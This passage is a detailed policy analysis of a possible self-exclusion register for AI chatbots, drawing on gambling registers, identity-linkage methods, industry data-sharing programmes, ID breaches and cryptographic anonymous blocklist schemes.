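People with a mental illness might be more likely to get around a register, which would matter a great deal for chatbots. At the Swedish clinic, 48% of patients who had gambled while excluded had another psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. With so few patients, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.178). In the 2020 survey, 72% of those who had gambled while excluded showed psychological distress, compared with 49% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.07). The 2022 survey did find a significant link between gambling while excluded and mental health problems.

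All three results link mental illness to evasion, but they can't show that one causes the other. People with the most severe gambling problems are more likely both to be unwell and to keep gambling, and losing money can itself cause distress. None of the studies examined whether people got around the register during an episode of illness, which is when a chatbot protection would have to work.

The evasion rates also count someone who gambled once in a year the same as someone who gambled every night. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite earlier research in which people who broke their exclusion still had fewer gambling problems afterwards, though they improved less than those who kept to it. Several of the Swedish interviewees described benefits. One found it relaxing to have handed over control, and another said he gambled smaller amounts after his exclusion ended. As with blocking software, many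 people who had found a way around the protection still valued it.

### Advertising to people who have excluded themselves

Legal gambling companies can't serve people on a self-exclusion register, and unlicensed companies compete for them. Many illegal gambling sites advertise that they aren't part of Gamstop, according to SBC News. People looking for a way around their exclusion may therefore find advertisements aimed at them, even if the companies have no access to the register.

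Some of this advertising imitates independent advice. Media Drum World's *Fake ‘experts’* (December 2026) reported on a Guardian investigation that found 28 websites using the names of British academics, at least six of whom study gambling harm. Most of the sites appeared to be affiliates, which earn commission by sending customers to casinos, and several promoted operators outside Gamstop. One professor who had researched gambling harm for 20 years was presented as a casino reviewer.

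Other casino sites had taken over expired web addresses, including those of a hospital trust and a sexual health research unit. An old address can keep its place in search results, so a person looking for help could end up at a casino. The organisation that manages British web addresses has suspended 140 addresses since July at the Gambling Commission's request, but the Guardian noted that new sites appear as fast as old ones disappear.

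Australians on the BetStop register told Eccles that offshore operators and marketing firms had contacted them directly. Licensed companies have also broken the rules, such as by sending birthday offers or alerts from an app that the person hadn't deleted. Marketing to people on the register accounted for 9.8% of complaints to ACMA. Marketing becomes legal again once an exclusion ends, and one company emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after theirs had ended. Eccles recommended banning companies from marketing to former registrants until they ask for it unprompted.

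Chatbot companies could advertise unrestricted conversations in the same way to people who had just reached a limit. A law that created a chatbot register could ban providers from mentioning the register in advertisements or contacting people because they are on it. The ban would work only on companies the regulator could reach, so search engines and app stores would have to deal with the rest. They might struggle to distinguish an advertisement aimed at people in crisis from one aimed at novelists tired of refusals.

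### What a chatbot register would store

Gambling registers record whether or not a person is excluded. Many people need chatbots for work, so a chatbot register would work better if it stored a protection level and an end date. The levels could match those for a device signal, with regular breaks at level 1 and a rule against encouraging delusions at level 2.

In March, someone who has had manic episodes might sign up for a year at level 2. In July, when they are hardly sleeping, they borrow a friend's laptop and log in to a chatbot they haven't used for months. The provider sends the account's email address to the register, which returns "level 2", and the chatbot follows the rules for that level. The provider checks again at the start of the next conversation, so it doesn't need to store the level. The register should return "none" both for people who have never signed up and for people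 whose term has ended, so that the provider can't tell who used to be on it.

Levels of protection would make false matches less harmful. A false match could stop a stranger from doing their work if the register excluded people completely, but at level 1 it would only give them some unwanted breaks. The register could therefore use fuzzy matching for the mildest level and require an exact match for anything stricter. Anyone who suspected a false match would need a quick way to correct it without explaining to the provider why they weren't in crisis.

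Chatbot users would also have less reason to leave than excluded gamblers do. An excluded gambler who wants to place any bet has to go to an unlicensed site, where none of the usual protections apply. Someone at level 2 could still use their normal chatbot to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet, and would meet the limit only when the conversation turned to the subjects it covers. But a person who badly wants a chatbot to confirm that they have a special mission would still have a reason to leave, because the limit would interfere with the main thing they want from it.

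### Who could misuse or refuse it

Someone could also sign another person up to the register without their consent. BetStop has had to investigate such cases, which can take a long time to resolve. An abusive partner who knew the victim's email password could do the same with a chatbot register, perhaps to stop the victim asking for advice about leaving. The register could confirm each request by phone and wait a day before applying the stricter levels, but this would also delay protection for a real user who felt a relapse coming. It would be better to apply the protection immediately, give the person a few days to report that someone else had requested it, and have staff check the claim.

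Official pressure is harder to prevent. One Swedish interviewee reported not getting debt relief because they hadn't spent a year on Spelpaus, and expected to have to do so before applying again. Courts, employers or insurers might also expect people with a psychiatric history to join a chatbot register. Limits that people accept under such pressure would no longer be self-chosen, so the law would have to ban organisations from asking whether someone was on the register.

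A chatbot register would hold more revealing information than a gambling one, because it would receive a query whenever someone in the country started a conversation with a participating chatbot. Even if each query contained only an email address, the register could build a record of who used which chatbot, how often and at what times. The law could require the register to delete queries immediately, but users would have to trust that it did. Cryptography can hide both the list and the queries, though that makes fuzzy matching much harder.

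BetStop already handles hundreds of queries every second, so volume shouldn't be an obstacle for a chatbot register. Betting companies pay for BetStop's budget of A$46.42 million over four years, or roughly A$330 a year for each person currently excluded. A chatbot register could charge providers according to how many users they have, so that none of them saved money by checking less often. It would also need to advertise, since only a third of Australians who had bet in the past year had heard of BetStop. Only about one in ten BetStop users has named a supporter, and the most common reason people gave for choosing not to was that they saw gambling as a private matter.

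The larger difficulty is making providers take part. Gambling companies need a licence, which a regulator can suspend. Chatbot providers generally don't, so a government would have to create a separate duty to check the register, probably starting with services above a certain number of users. Smaller and foreign providers would remain outside it. People could use them to get around the register, as gamblers use unlicensed casinos, but legally, often for free, and with no winnings for the company to withhold.

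### Matching a person to an email address

All this assumes that the provider knows whom to look up in the register. Online gambling companies in Britain have to verify their customers' identities, as the Gambling Commission repeated in August 2026 (*Blog posts*). They also take payments, which usually leave a name. Many chatbots ask only for an email address, and some answer visitors who haven't logged in at all. Even if the register had checked someone's passport, a provider with no identity details of its own couldn't match that person to a user.

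The least intrusive option would be to match email addresses and phone numbers alone. A person could list every address and number they use and confirm each with a code, without showing any documents. The protection would then cover their existing accounts with every participating provider, including forgotten ones, and any new account under one of those addresses. This would improve on a setting stored in one account, especially for people who keep using familiar chatbots when they become unwell.

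But users could get around the protection with a new email address, which takes a few minutes to create. Requiring a phone number as well would make this harder, because most people have only one or two numbers. It would also shut out people who don't have a phone or don't want to give their number to a company that will read their most private thoughts. Full identity checks would bring a chatbot register close to the standard of Spelpaus, where evasion is still common, but every user would have to go through them to protect the few who had signed up. Without these checks, a provider would need another way to recognise that a new account belonged to someone on the register.

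## Recognising the same person across accounts and companies

A provider can recognise a returning user from something they declare, such as a passport or a phone number. It can also infer who they are from clues such as their device's settings and the subjects they write about. Once it knows that a new account belongs to someone with a self-chosen protection, it can apply the protection there without the user doing anything. The methods of identity linkage differ a lot in which exits they close:

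| Method | Exits it can close | How it goes wrong | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Second account, new device, other companies | Misses borrowed documents and shuts out people who have none | Legal name, birth date, document number and often a scan |
| Face | Second account, new device, other companies | Confuses people who look alike | A description of a face, which the person can't replace |
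| Phone number | The same three, until the person gets another number | Can pass a protection on to the number's next owner | A number that many other companies also hold |
| Single sign-on | The same three, where the services accept the same login | Misses a second login account | The sign-on company's log of which chatbots the person uses |
| Payment card | The same three, but only for paid accounts | Misses other cards and confuses people who share one | Billing details |
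| Device fingerprint | Second account and logged-out use, on one device | Loses track when the device changes and confuses identical devices | A history of visits from that device |
| Writing and behaviour | Potentially every exit that involves a provider | Needs a lot of text | A profile of what the person talks about |

With the first five methods, people can still avoid their protections by using a chatbot without logging in, unless the provider requires everyone to log in. None of the seven methods covers a model that runs on the person's own computer.

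### Details the user declares

A provider usually checks an identity document by asking the user for a photograph of it, often with a selfie to show that the document is theirs. The provider can then compare names, birth dates and document numbers across accounts. People can still borrow someone else's document. In Sweden, for example, some excluded gamblers used another person's identity.

Face recognition can work without a document. Software converts a photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and treats two faces as the same person if their templates are similar enough. Checking a selfie against one passport photo takes a single comparison. To link accounts, the provider has to compare each user's face with everyone on the list of people who opted in, and each comparison could produce a false match. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons.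 Against a list of 10,000 people, someone who never opted in has about a 1% chance of a false match. If a chatbot has 990,000 users who never opted in, almost 10,000 of them would be wrongly matched, about as many people as are on the list. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the people who had asked for protection.

Users can also fool face scans. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026), an opinion article by a researcher at RAND, reports that some users of the gaming platform Roblox got past its age check with avatars or a photo of Kurt Cobain. One boy who drew wrinkles and stubble on his face with a marker was placed in the over-21 category. AVPA (2026), the trade association for age-check companies, maintains that such tricks don't easily work on systems that meet recognised technical standards, because those systems check that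 a live person is in front of the camera.

A phone number or payment card reveals less. But phone companies reassign old numbers, so a stranger could inherit the previous owner's protection, and a card identifies only people who pay.

Single sign-on lets someone log in to many services with one account, such as Google or Apple. The sign-on company sends each service an identifier for that person. If every service receives the same identifier, two chatbot providers can tell that they share a user, so some sign-on systems send each service a different one. The sign-on company could instead store the protection level itself and include it with every login. Providers wouldn't need to exchange anything, but the sign-on company would learn which chatbots the person used and when. The person could also avoid the protection by signing up with an email address.

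### Device fingerprints

A device fingerprint combines many small details about a device and its browser. A script on a web page reads details of the browser's settings and graphics hardware, and may have the browser draw a hidden image, which comes out slightly differently on different machines. The script then condenses the results into a short code. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026) describes a field study of WebGPU, a newer source of such details that gives websites access to the device's graphics chip. Volunteers pressed a button on a public page, which then recorded what their graphics chip could do, the output it produced and how long it took.

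*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites research that found fingerprinting on over a quarter of the 10,000 most popular websites. Such surveys rely on automated visits, but when researchers followed 30 people's browsing for ten weeks in *Beyond the Crawl* (2025), they found that automated visits missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites these people encountered, partly because the software couldn't log in. Much chatbot use happens behind a login, so these surveys may be a poor guide to fingerprinting on chatbot sites.

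Estimates of how many browser fingerprints are unique depend heavily on who is in the sample. Panopticlick, an experiment by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found in 2010 that 84% of about 470,000 browsers had unique fingerprints. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry found in 2018 that only 34% of about two million fingerprints from a popular French website were unique. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, concludes that it is unclear whether such results hold for other devices and populations. It also reports that 80% of fingerprints change within ten days.

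A provider that sees someone every day may be able to follow those changes, but it could fail to recognise someone who returns after two months. A fingerprint is therefore better suited to a suicidal crisis that passes within hours, when a person might log out and come straight back, than to a manic episode months after they set the limit. In either case, it can't recognise someone who uses a friend's laptop.

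### Writing and behaviour

OpenAI and at least one other company predict users' ages from what they write, according to Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens*. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it didn't publish the share of teenagers its system identifies, the Los Angeles Times article notes. Even if age prediction works well, linking accounts is harder because it requires picking out one person rather than sorting people into two groups.

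Language models have become surprisingly good at that. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that matches accounts in four steps:

1. A language model reads each account's posts and summarises identifying details, such as the person's job, interests and way of writing.
2. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers and finds the accounts whose lists are most similar.
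3. A stronger model compares these candidates and picks the likeliest match, or none.
4. The system ranks its matches by confidence, so that its users can ignore the doubtful ones.

In one test, the system had to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after a model had removed names and links. When 99% of its matches were correct (its precision), it found 45% of the owners (its recall). An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1% at the same precision.

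Another test more closely resembles a chatbot user opening a new account. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an older and a newer set, with a one-year gap between them, and mixed the newer sets with 5,000 sets from other people. The system matched about a third of the users' older sets to their newer ones at 99% precision. Lermen and colleagues extend the trend from smaller tests to estimate that it would still match about 35% at 90% precision among a million candidates, though they warn that the figure is rough.

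The Reddit accounts had hundreds of comments each, whereas a new chatbot account starts with one message. In a third test, which matched people by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who mentioned one film in both sets and 48% for those who mentioned ten or more. The system also relies more on what people write about than on their style. Someone who becomes manic may drop their usual subjects, so a provider might fail to recognise them when they need the protection.

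Other details suggest a provider could do better than these tests. The tests used models that are now about a year old, and people may tell a chatbot more about themselves than they post on a forum. In a separate experiment, Lermen's team gave transcripts of scientists' interviews with an AI about their work to an AI agent with web search. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists it tried, although the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

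A further difficulty is that most new accounts don't belong to anyone on the list. If *π* is the share of accounts that do, Lermen and colleagues calculate precision as

*πT* ÷ (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *T* is the share of those accounts that the system matches to the right person, *M* is the share it matches to the wrong one, and *F* is the share of all other accounts that it wrongly matches to somebody. In the earlier example, about one in 500 users who sent no signal had opted in. If the system finds 35% of them, never mixes them up with each other and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, it will still make about 14 wrong matches for each correct one. To be right nine times out of ten, it would have to flag fewer than one in 12,000 of the others.

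The system can reach that level by reporting a match only when its confidence is very high. Even when only one account in 10,000 had a match, it found at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. But a provider this cautious would miss about nine in ten of the people it was looking for.

### What companies already tell each other

Online companies already share information about dangerous users. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched Lantern in 2023 to help companies fight child sexual exploitation across platforms. Lantern had 31 members at the end of 2025, and TikTok's American joint venture was joining in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026).

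Members call each item they share a signal, though it is a warning about abuse and not a user's request for protection. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 such items in that year:

- 574,702 web addresses
- 369,230 hashes, which are codes that let a computer recognise a known image or video
- 32,729 keywords and AI prompts
- 6,941 pieces of account information

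Less than 1% of the items were therefore account information. Account information is much more sensitive than the rest because it can include someone's name, date of birth, gender or contact details, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's risks to human rights before its launch.

A company may share an item only if the law allows it, the item relates to a breach of its rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it is necessary and proportionate. Staff must review it first. Companies that receive it must investigate for themselves before they act, and Lantern doesn't support automatic enforcement. If the suspected offender is a child, the company sends the information directly to the other company concerned. Mistakes can still be hard to undo. BSR warned that if several companies closed a person's accounts because of one false report, the person would have to appeal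 to each one separately.

Lantern shows that companies can link a person's accounts across platforms. After Meta shared Discord usernames and web addresses connected to a 17-year-old suspected of coercing girls, Roblox found other accounts linked to a user it had already banned. Lantern members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025. But the Tech Coalition wants members to share several details about each suspect to improve the chance of a match, and trained investigators are actively looking for these people.

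Thrive, a similar programme, is closer in subject to self-chosen protections. The Mental Health Coalition set it up in 2024 with Meta, Snap and TikTok to stop harmful material about suicide and self-harm spreading between platforms. Davis (2024), in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online*, says the companies would start by sharing hashes of graphic images and videos, and of content encouraging viral self-harm challenges. Each company can then look for the same material on its own service. Thrive uses the same Meta technology as Lantern, but its initial hashes include nothing that identifies an account or a person.

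A shared list of self-chosen protections would combine Thrive's subject with Lantern's personal details. Lantern's members can justify sharing a suspect's details without consent because children are at risk. Someone who has asked chatbots not to encourage their delusions hasn't broken any rule, so only their own wishes can justify telling other companies. Lantern's safeguards wouldn't suit this person either, because if staff at each company had to review the evidence before acting, strangers would read about the person's illness while the person waited to start a conversation. A better scheme would share only the protection level and whatever the company needed to recognise the person, and forbid any other use of the information.

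### The case for linkage

Suppose someone becomes manic months after setting a limit, buys a new phone and uses a new email address to open an account with a different company. A device lock, a signal and a register that holds only their old contact details would all fail to recognise them, but a face or document check could. Among the methods described so far, only linkage can recognise a person who opens a new account on a new device.

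Recognising users across accounts would, like a self-binding directive, carry out what they asked for while they were well. Companies already recognise people for their own purposes, such as targeting advertisements and keeping out banned users, so it would be strange to refuse someone who wants to be recognised for their own protection. Governments are also making more companies check ages, which means some of the necessary equipment will exist anyway.

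### Whose consent, and for how long

The person's consent doesn't cover everyone else whom the provider has to examine. The provider must scan every user's face to find listed people that way, or profile every conversation to find them by their writing, including the conversations of people who logged out to stay anonymous. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026) makes the same objection to age checks, which apply to adults as well as children. Age checks are at least meant to protect a large group, whereas linkage would mean examining everyone for the sake of the few who had asked for it.

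Consent can also be hard to withdraw. A company can delete a face template, but every other company that received it would have to delete it too. In Lantern, for example, companies can remove only the items they uploaded themselves. A user whose template is stolen also can't change their face as they would a password.

Withdrawing consent can also be too easy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A provider that relied on consent to store someone's facial data might therefore have to delete it on request, even if the person asked during a manic episode, and the protection would stop working on new accounts. A law could let the provider keep the data on another basis until the end of a removal delay, but the person would then no longer control the data.

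Once a company can recognise people, it may find other uses for that ability. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) reports that the companion service Character.AI told users it might share their data with advertising partners. The article suggests that smaller companies in particular might be tempted to make money from data they collect for age checks. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use writing-based matching to identify dissidents and journalists. A rule against such uses would help, but American rules for age-check data may already be too weak. In EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026), three advocacy groups criticised the Federal Trade Commission's policy as "a weak federal floor".

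### What happened to people's documents

Companies that check identities have already lost large numbers of documents. In September 2026, IDScan, which checks IDs for car rental companies, shops and cannabis dispensaries, confirmed that hackers had got into customer data. The journalist Brian Krebs had found an online market selling the scans. Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026) lists what was on offer:

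- more than 153 million driver's licences
- 10 million identity cards
- 3 million travel documents
- 579,000 medical cards

Krebs found his own licence, photographed in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light, with a timestamp from a day he flew to a family funeral. The sellers boasted that they had been copying new data for over a year, according to Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*. IDScan posted a notice on its website but told search engines not to list the page (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*), so people had little chance of finding it.

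Biometric Update points out that customers had handed physical cards to clerks, who scanned them, so this wasn't a breach of online age checks. It argues that digital credentials could have prevented the theft because people would have shown less, which is a fair defence of better age checks. The theft still shows what can happen when one company stores documents for many others. The stolen medical cards, some of them for cannabis dispensaries, revealed something about people's health as well as their identity.

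A smaller breach at Discord, a chat platform, is closer to what a chatbot provider might face. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) reports that hackers accessed a customer service contractor's data, including government IDs that users had to submit to appeal against decisions about their age. Linking accounts would create the same risk for anyone who had to prove that the software had mistaken them for a listed person.

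### The scientists' letter and the industry's reply

In early March 2026, security and privacy researchers published an open letter against laws that require online age checks. Techdirt later counted 438 signatories from 32 countries. In *Computer Scientists Caution Against Internet Age-Verification Mandates*, Tuccille (2026) describes their main concerns as censorship, centralised power and loss of privacy. The researchers also argued that people can easily get around the checks, for instance by borrowing credentials or buying accounts, and asked governments to wait until scientists agree on the benefits and harms.

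AVPA replied that the researchers had judged the whole field by its worst designs. A well-built check can confirm that someone is an adult without revealing who they are or letting companies follow them across services, so it doesn't have to create a new identity database. This is a strong defence of age checks, but it doesn't apply to linkage, which works only if companies can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Linkage also requires storing something to recognise the user next time, whereas an age check can delete the user's data once it has a result.

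The association's other replies only partly apply here. It says most children can't easily pay for fake credentials, but adults can. To avoid excluding people without documents or smartphones, it recommends offering several kinds of check, including payment cards, phone numbers and face scans. That would be fairer but would make it harder to recognise the same person across providers, because someone who showed a passport to one could use a card with the next and appear to be a new person.

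The researchers also warned that users would move to riskier sites. AVPA answers that young Australians were only temporarily interested in unregulated social media and found the alternatives disappointing. People have a reason to return to a social network if their friends are there. A chatbot doesn't depend on other users in the same way, so someone who moves to an unprotected chatbot may have less reason to come back.

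Some industry proposals would still make linkage safer. Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech* describes calls for independent audits, strict limits on data collection, and separate roles. For example, one company could check a face, another could hold the list, and only the chatbot provider would see the conversation. This would limit what each company learned, but everyone would still have to submit to the check.

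A provider could avoid that by linking only its own accounts and using only details it already has. When someone sets a protection, the provider could offer to extend it to any account with the same phone number or payment card, including accounts they open later. This would miss an account with a new number, but it would make it harder to get around the protection with a second account, without asking other users to show their face or a passport.

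## Cryptographic checks that do not reveal who is asking

Companies could recognise someone across their services by phone number, but they would have to share a list of numbers, and a list of people who fear a psychotic episode would be dangerous to pass around. Companies often scramble such details before sharing them, but this hides much less than it seems to. The best methods let a chatbot confirm that a visitor isn't on a list without learning who the visitor is.

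### Scrambled phone numbers

A hash function turns any input, such as a phone number, into a string of characters that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can run the function backwards. A register could hash the number of everyone who had asked for protection and send the results to every provider. When someone logged in, the provider would hash their number and look for a match.

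But anyone who has the list of hashes can recover every number on it by guessing. There are 10¹⁰ possible ten-digit numbers, so a machine that hashes 10⁹ of them a second can try them all in ten seconds. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, 2022) reports running through every mobile number in the world in less than 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An employer who has a job applicant's number can check whether it is on the list by hashing that one number.

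Hashed names are no safer. According to *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a hash is irreversible only if the input is random and comes from a set too large to search, which now means at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities. At 10⁹ guesses a second, searching a set that size would take about 10²² years. Australians have fewer than 400,000 distinct surnames, and hashing them all takes seconds.

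A deliberately slow hash function helps a little. If each guess took a tenth of a second, trying every ten-digit number would take one processor about 32 years, but the employer would still get an answer almost at once.

Staff at the FTC, the American consumer regulator, warned in 2024 that hashed data isn't anonymous. Their examples included BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The regulator alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used that information to target advertisements.

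### Asking about one person at a time

The register could keep its list private and let chatbot providers check one user at a time, as BetStop does for betting companies. But the register's operator would then learn who uses which chatbot. An oblivious lookup prevents this by hiding from the operator which number is being checked. It uses private set intersection, as the hidden blocklist for devices does, except that the provider takes the device's place and checks the user's number.

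| Method | What the register learns | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shared list of hashes | Nothing about visits | Potentially every number on the list |
| Ordinary lookup | Who uses which chatbot, and when | Whether this user is listed |
| Oblivious lookup | That a provider asked about somebody, and when | Whether this user is listed |
| Anonymous blocklist | That somebody unknown has joined | Whether the visitor proved they aren't listed |

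Oblivious lookups don't stop a provider from checking people who aren't its users. Hagen's team make this point about messaging apps, where an attacker can submit phone numbers one after another to find out who has an account. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) shows that such attacks still work, on a scale of three billion accounts. A chatbot register could limit how many lookups each provider makes, but a provider that makes three million legitimate lookups a day could hide a few thousand improper ones among them.

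A self-exclusion list should be small enough for private set intersection, which Hagen and colleagues judged too slow for messaging apps with billions of users. At 32 bytes an entry, a list of 10,000 people takes up 320 kilobytes, and one as long as Gamstop's takes up about 20 megabytes.

An oblivious lookup would be an easy improvement to a register that matches phone numbers or email addresses, but a listed person could still easily get a new number or address.

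### A list that nobody can read

In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum foresaw that people would constantly have to show electronic credentials, which would badly harm their privacy. As *Anonymous credentials* (2026) recounts, he proposed the anonymous credential, a digital certificate that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who the holder is. Researchers later used the idea to build anonymous blocklists, which let a forum ban an abusive user without learning their name.

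A self-exclusion list could work in much the same way, except that users would put themselves on it:

1. An issuer checks who the person is and that they don't already have a credential. The person's phone picks a random secret key, *k*, and sends the issuer a commitment, Com(*k*, *r*). This works like a sealed envelope: the random number *r* stops anyone from guessing the contents, and the phone can't change them later. The issuer signs the envelope, and the phone keeps the signature, *σ*.
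2. To join the list, the phone picks a new random number, *n*, and calculates a tag, *t* = F(*k*, *n*). F is a pseudorandom function, which mixes the two numbers into something that looks random to anyone without the key. The phone sends the pair (*n*, *t*) to the register with an end date, and proves that the tag comes from a key the issuer has signed.
3. At the start of each conversation, the phone tries its key on every entry in the latest list. If none of the tags is its own, it sends the chatbot a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and gives away nothing else.
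4. If the proof is valid, the chatbot provides its normal version. If the proof is missing or wrong, the chatbot provides the protective default.
5. On the end date the register deletes the pair, and the phone can produce valid proofs again. To leave early, the user proves that they hold the key behind an entry, and the register deletes it after the removal delay.

If *L* is the list, the phone proves this statement in step 3:

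*σ* is the issuer's valid signature on Com(*k*, *r*), and F(*k*, *nᵢ*) ≠ *tᵢ* for every pair (*nᵢ*, *tᵢ*) in *L*.

The provider knows *L* and has the issuer's public key for checking signatures. The phone never reveals *k*, *r* or *σ*. Both halves of the statement must use the same *k*, or a listed person could combine their real signature with an invented key that isn't on the list.

Forum blocklists also require a new pair from each visitor, so that the forum can ban them later. A self-exclusion scheme should omit this step, because a chatbot that held such a pair could add the visitor to the list without asking. Instead, the chatbot can send a random number for the phone to build into its proof, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

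Without this scheme, only linking people's identities across accounts could protect someone who becomes manic, buys a new phone and opens an account with a new company. The new phone has no credential, so it can't send a proof, and the issuer won't give them a second credential. They therefore get the protected version, although neither the company nor the register's operator knows who they are. The company can't tell whether a visitor without a proof is on the list, has left their phone at home or never had a credential.

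The register could keep a separate list for each level of protection. Someone who proved they weren't on the level 2 list but sent no proof for level 1 would get level 1.

### Five ways to prove absence

BLAC, the oldest of five schemes that could do this, proves the statement one entry at a time. Henry and Goldberg, in *Thinking Inside the BLAC Box*, explain that the user shows separately that each entry came from somebody else's key, which takes a great deal of computation with even a few hundred entries. They made BLAC faster by proving many of these statements together. In the original scheme, each entry adds 144 bytes to the proof. Rosenberg (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, calculates that a list of four million entries would need a 549 MiB proof. Even for a list as long as Gamstop's, a phone would have to upload about 89 megabytes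 at the start of every conversation.

SNARKBlock, which Rosenberg and colleagues presented in 2022, divides the list into chunks. For each chunk, the phone proves once that it isn't listed there and keeps the proof. At each visit, it combines these proofs into a new one, which also shows that they all used the same key. The provider can't link the new proof to earlier visits, even though the phone reuses most of the earlier computation. For four million entries, the proof is 130 KiB, more than 4,000 times smaller than BLAC's.

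ALPACA (2025) keeps one running proof and adds each new entry to it, so the proof stays the same size however long the list gets. *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses all the tags into a single number, called an accumulator, and also reports a constant proof size.

*Federated Anonymous Blocklisting across Service Providers and its Application to Group Messaging* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require the phone to test every entry. Each list has a public number, *s*, and a person's tag on that list is always F(*k*, *s*), so the phone can work out the only tag it could have there. If the list is in numerical order and goes straight from 40 to 57, someone whose tag is 50 can't be on it. The phone proves that 40 and 57 are neighbours on the list and that its own tag falls between them, without revealing any of the three numbers.

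| Scheme | Proof size | User's work when the list changes | When an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAC | 549 MiB for 4 million entries | None in advance, but a full proof at every visit | The next proof is slightly shorter |
| SNARKBlock | 130 KiB for 4 million entries | About 18 seconds for each changed chunk of 1,024 entries | Everyone redoes the chunk it was in |
| ALPACA | The same for any list | About 0.4 seconds for each new entry | The entry stays, with a signature that cancels it |
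| ShadowBlock | The same for any list | 0.30 to 0.35 seconds for 2 to 18 changes | Everyone makes a small update |
| Soler and colleagues | Grows with the number of lists, not their length | None, apart from getting the current list | Nothing to redo |

The times for SNARKBlock and ALPACA come from Soler and colleagues, who ran both on the same machine as their own scheme. ShadowBlock's come from Deng and colleagues, who started with a list of 1,024 entries. In their tests, producing a proof after an update took 0.54 seconds with SNARKBlock, 1.05 seconds with BLAC and between 7.4 and 17.5 seconds with ALPACA. They used SNARKBlock chunks of only 16 entries, which reduces the computation needed for each change but would require very many chunks on a long list.

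ShadowBlock looks best on these figures, but its mathematics needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper gives two conflicting rules for adding an entry to the accumulator, one that multiplies the old value and one that raises it to a power. Its printed test for absence also seems reversed, since on a list with a single entry, the person listed would pass and everyone else would fail. These may be errors in the write-up and not in the software.

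### When entries expire

Every entry on a self-exclusion list should have an end date, unlike a forum ban, which may be permanent, so the system must be able to remove entries. Rosenberg explains that when an entry is removed in SNARKBlock, users have to redo their proofs only for the chunk of the list that held it. Deng and colleagues say that deleting even one entry forces all remaining users to regenerate their proofs, which would make SNARKBlock a poor choice here. But their own measurements suggest a smaller problem, because a removal took 0.54 seconds, the same as most additions.

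The total computing time can still be large. Suppose 10,000 people have each signed up for a year and their end dates are spread evenly, so about 27 entries expire every day. With ten chunks of about 1,000 entries, nearly every chunk would lose an entry each day. At 18 seconds a chunk, every phone would spend about three minutes a day redoing proofs. Across the 990,000 users in the earlier example who never opted in, that is roughly 49,000 hours of computing a day.

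Rosenberg suggests letting entries expire in batches. The register could put everyone whose protection ends in the same month, about 830 people, into one chunk and delete that chunk at the end of the month. Nobody would have to redo anything, and the only drawback for people on the list would be that each term ran to the end of a month. New entries should take effect quickly, so the register could hold them in a buffer of small chunks before moving them into larger ones.

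A new phone would still have to start from the beginning of the list, which for one as long as Gamstop's would mean about 600 chunks and three hours of computing. Rosenberg proposes letting new members skip the parts of the list older than their credential, though this would reveal roughly when they joined. Skipping them wouldn't be safe for someone restoring an old key on a new phone, because their own entry could be in the part they skipped.

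ALPACA would take about 11 seconds a day to process 27 new entries, but someone who hadn't used a chatbot for a year would have 10,000 entries to process, which would take over an hour. The list also never gets shorter. According to Deng and colleagues, ALPACA can only mark an old entry as cancelled, and only the person it belonged to then has to recompute their proof.

The scheme by Soler's team seems the best fit for a self-exclusion register. They designed it for messaging groups that enforce each other's bans, where a newcomer must prove they are not on any list the group trusts. The proof takes about 15 seconds for 100 lists, but a chatbot might need to check only one national register, which suggests a time of well under a second on similar hardware. Phones should download the whole list rather than request only their own place in it, because that request would reveal who the user is.

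A person always has the same pseudonym within one group, so a chatbot that used the scheme unchanged could recognise returning visitors even if they never logged in. It could perhaps avoid this by using a new public number for every visit, though Soler and colleagues don't analyse that version. The register's number would still have to stay the same, so anyone who kept old copies of the list could see that someone had signed up again, but not who.

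Another scheme in Rosenberg's thesis, zk-promises, stores the restriction in a private record that the user carries. The record might contain "level 2 until 1 June", and the phone would prove at each visit that the latest version allowed full access. The scheme supports temporary bans, and a proof takes less than a second. The difficult part is stopping people from presenting an older record, which requires a public noticeboard of changes.

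### Who could issue the credential

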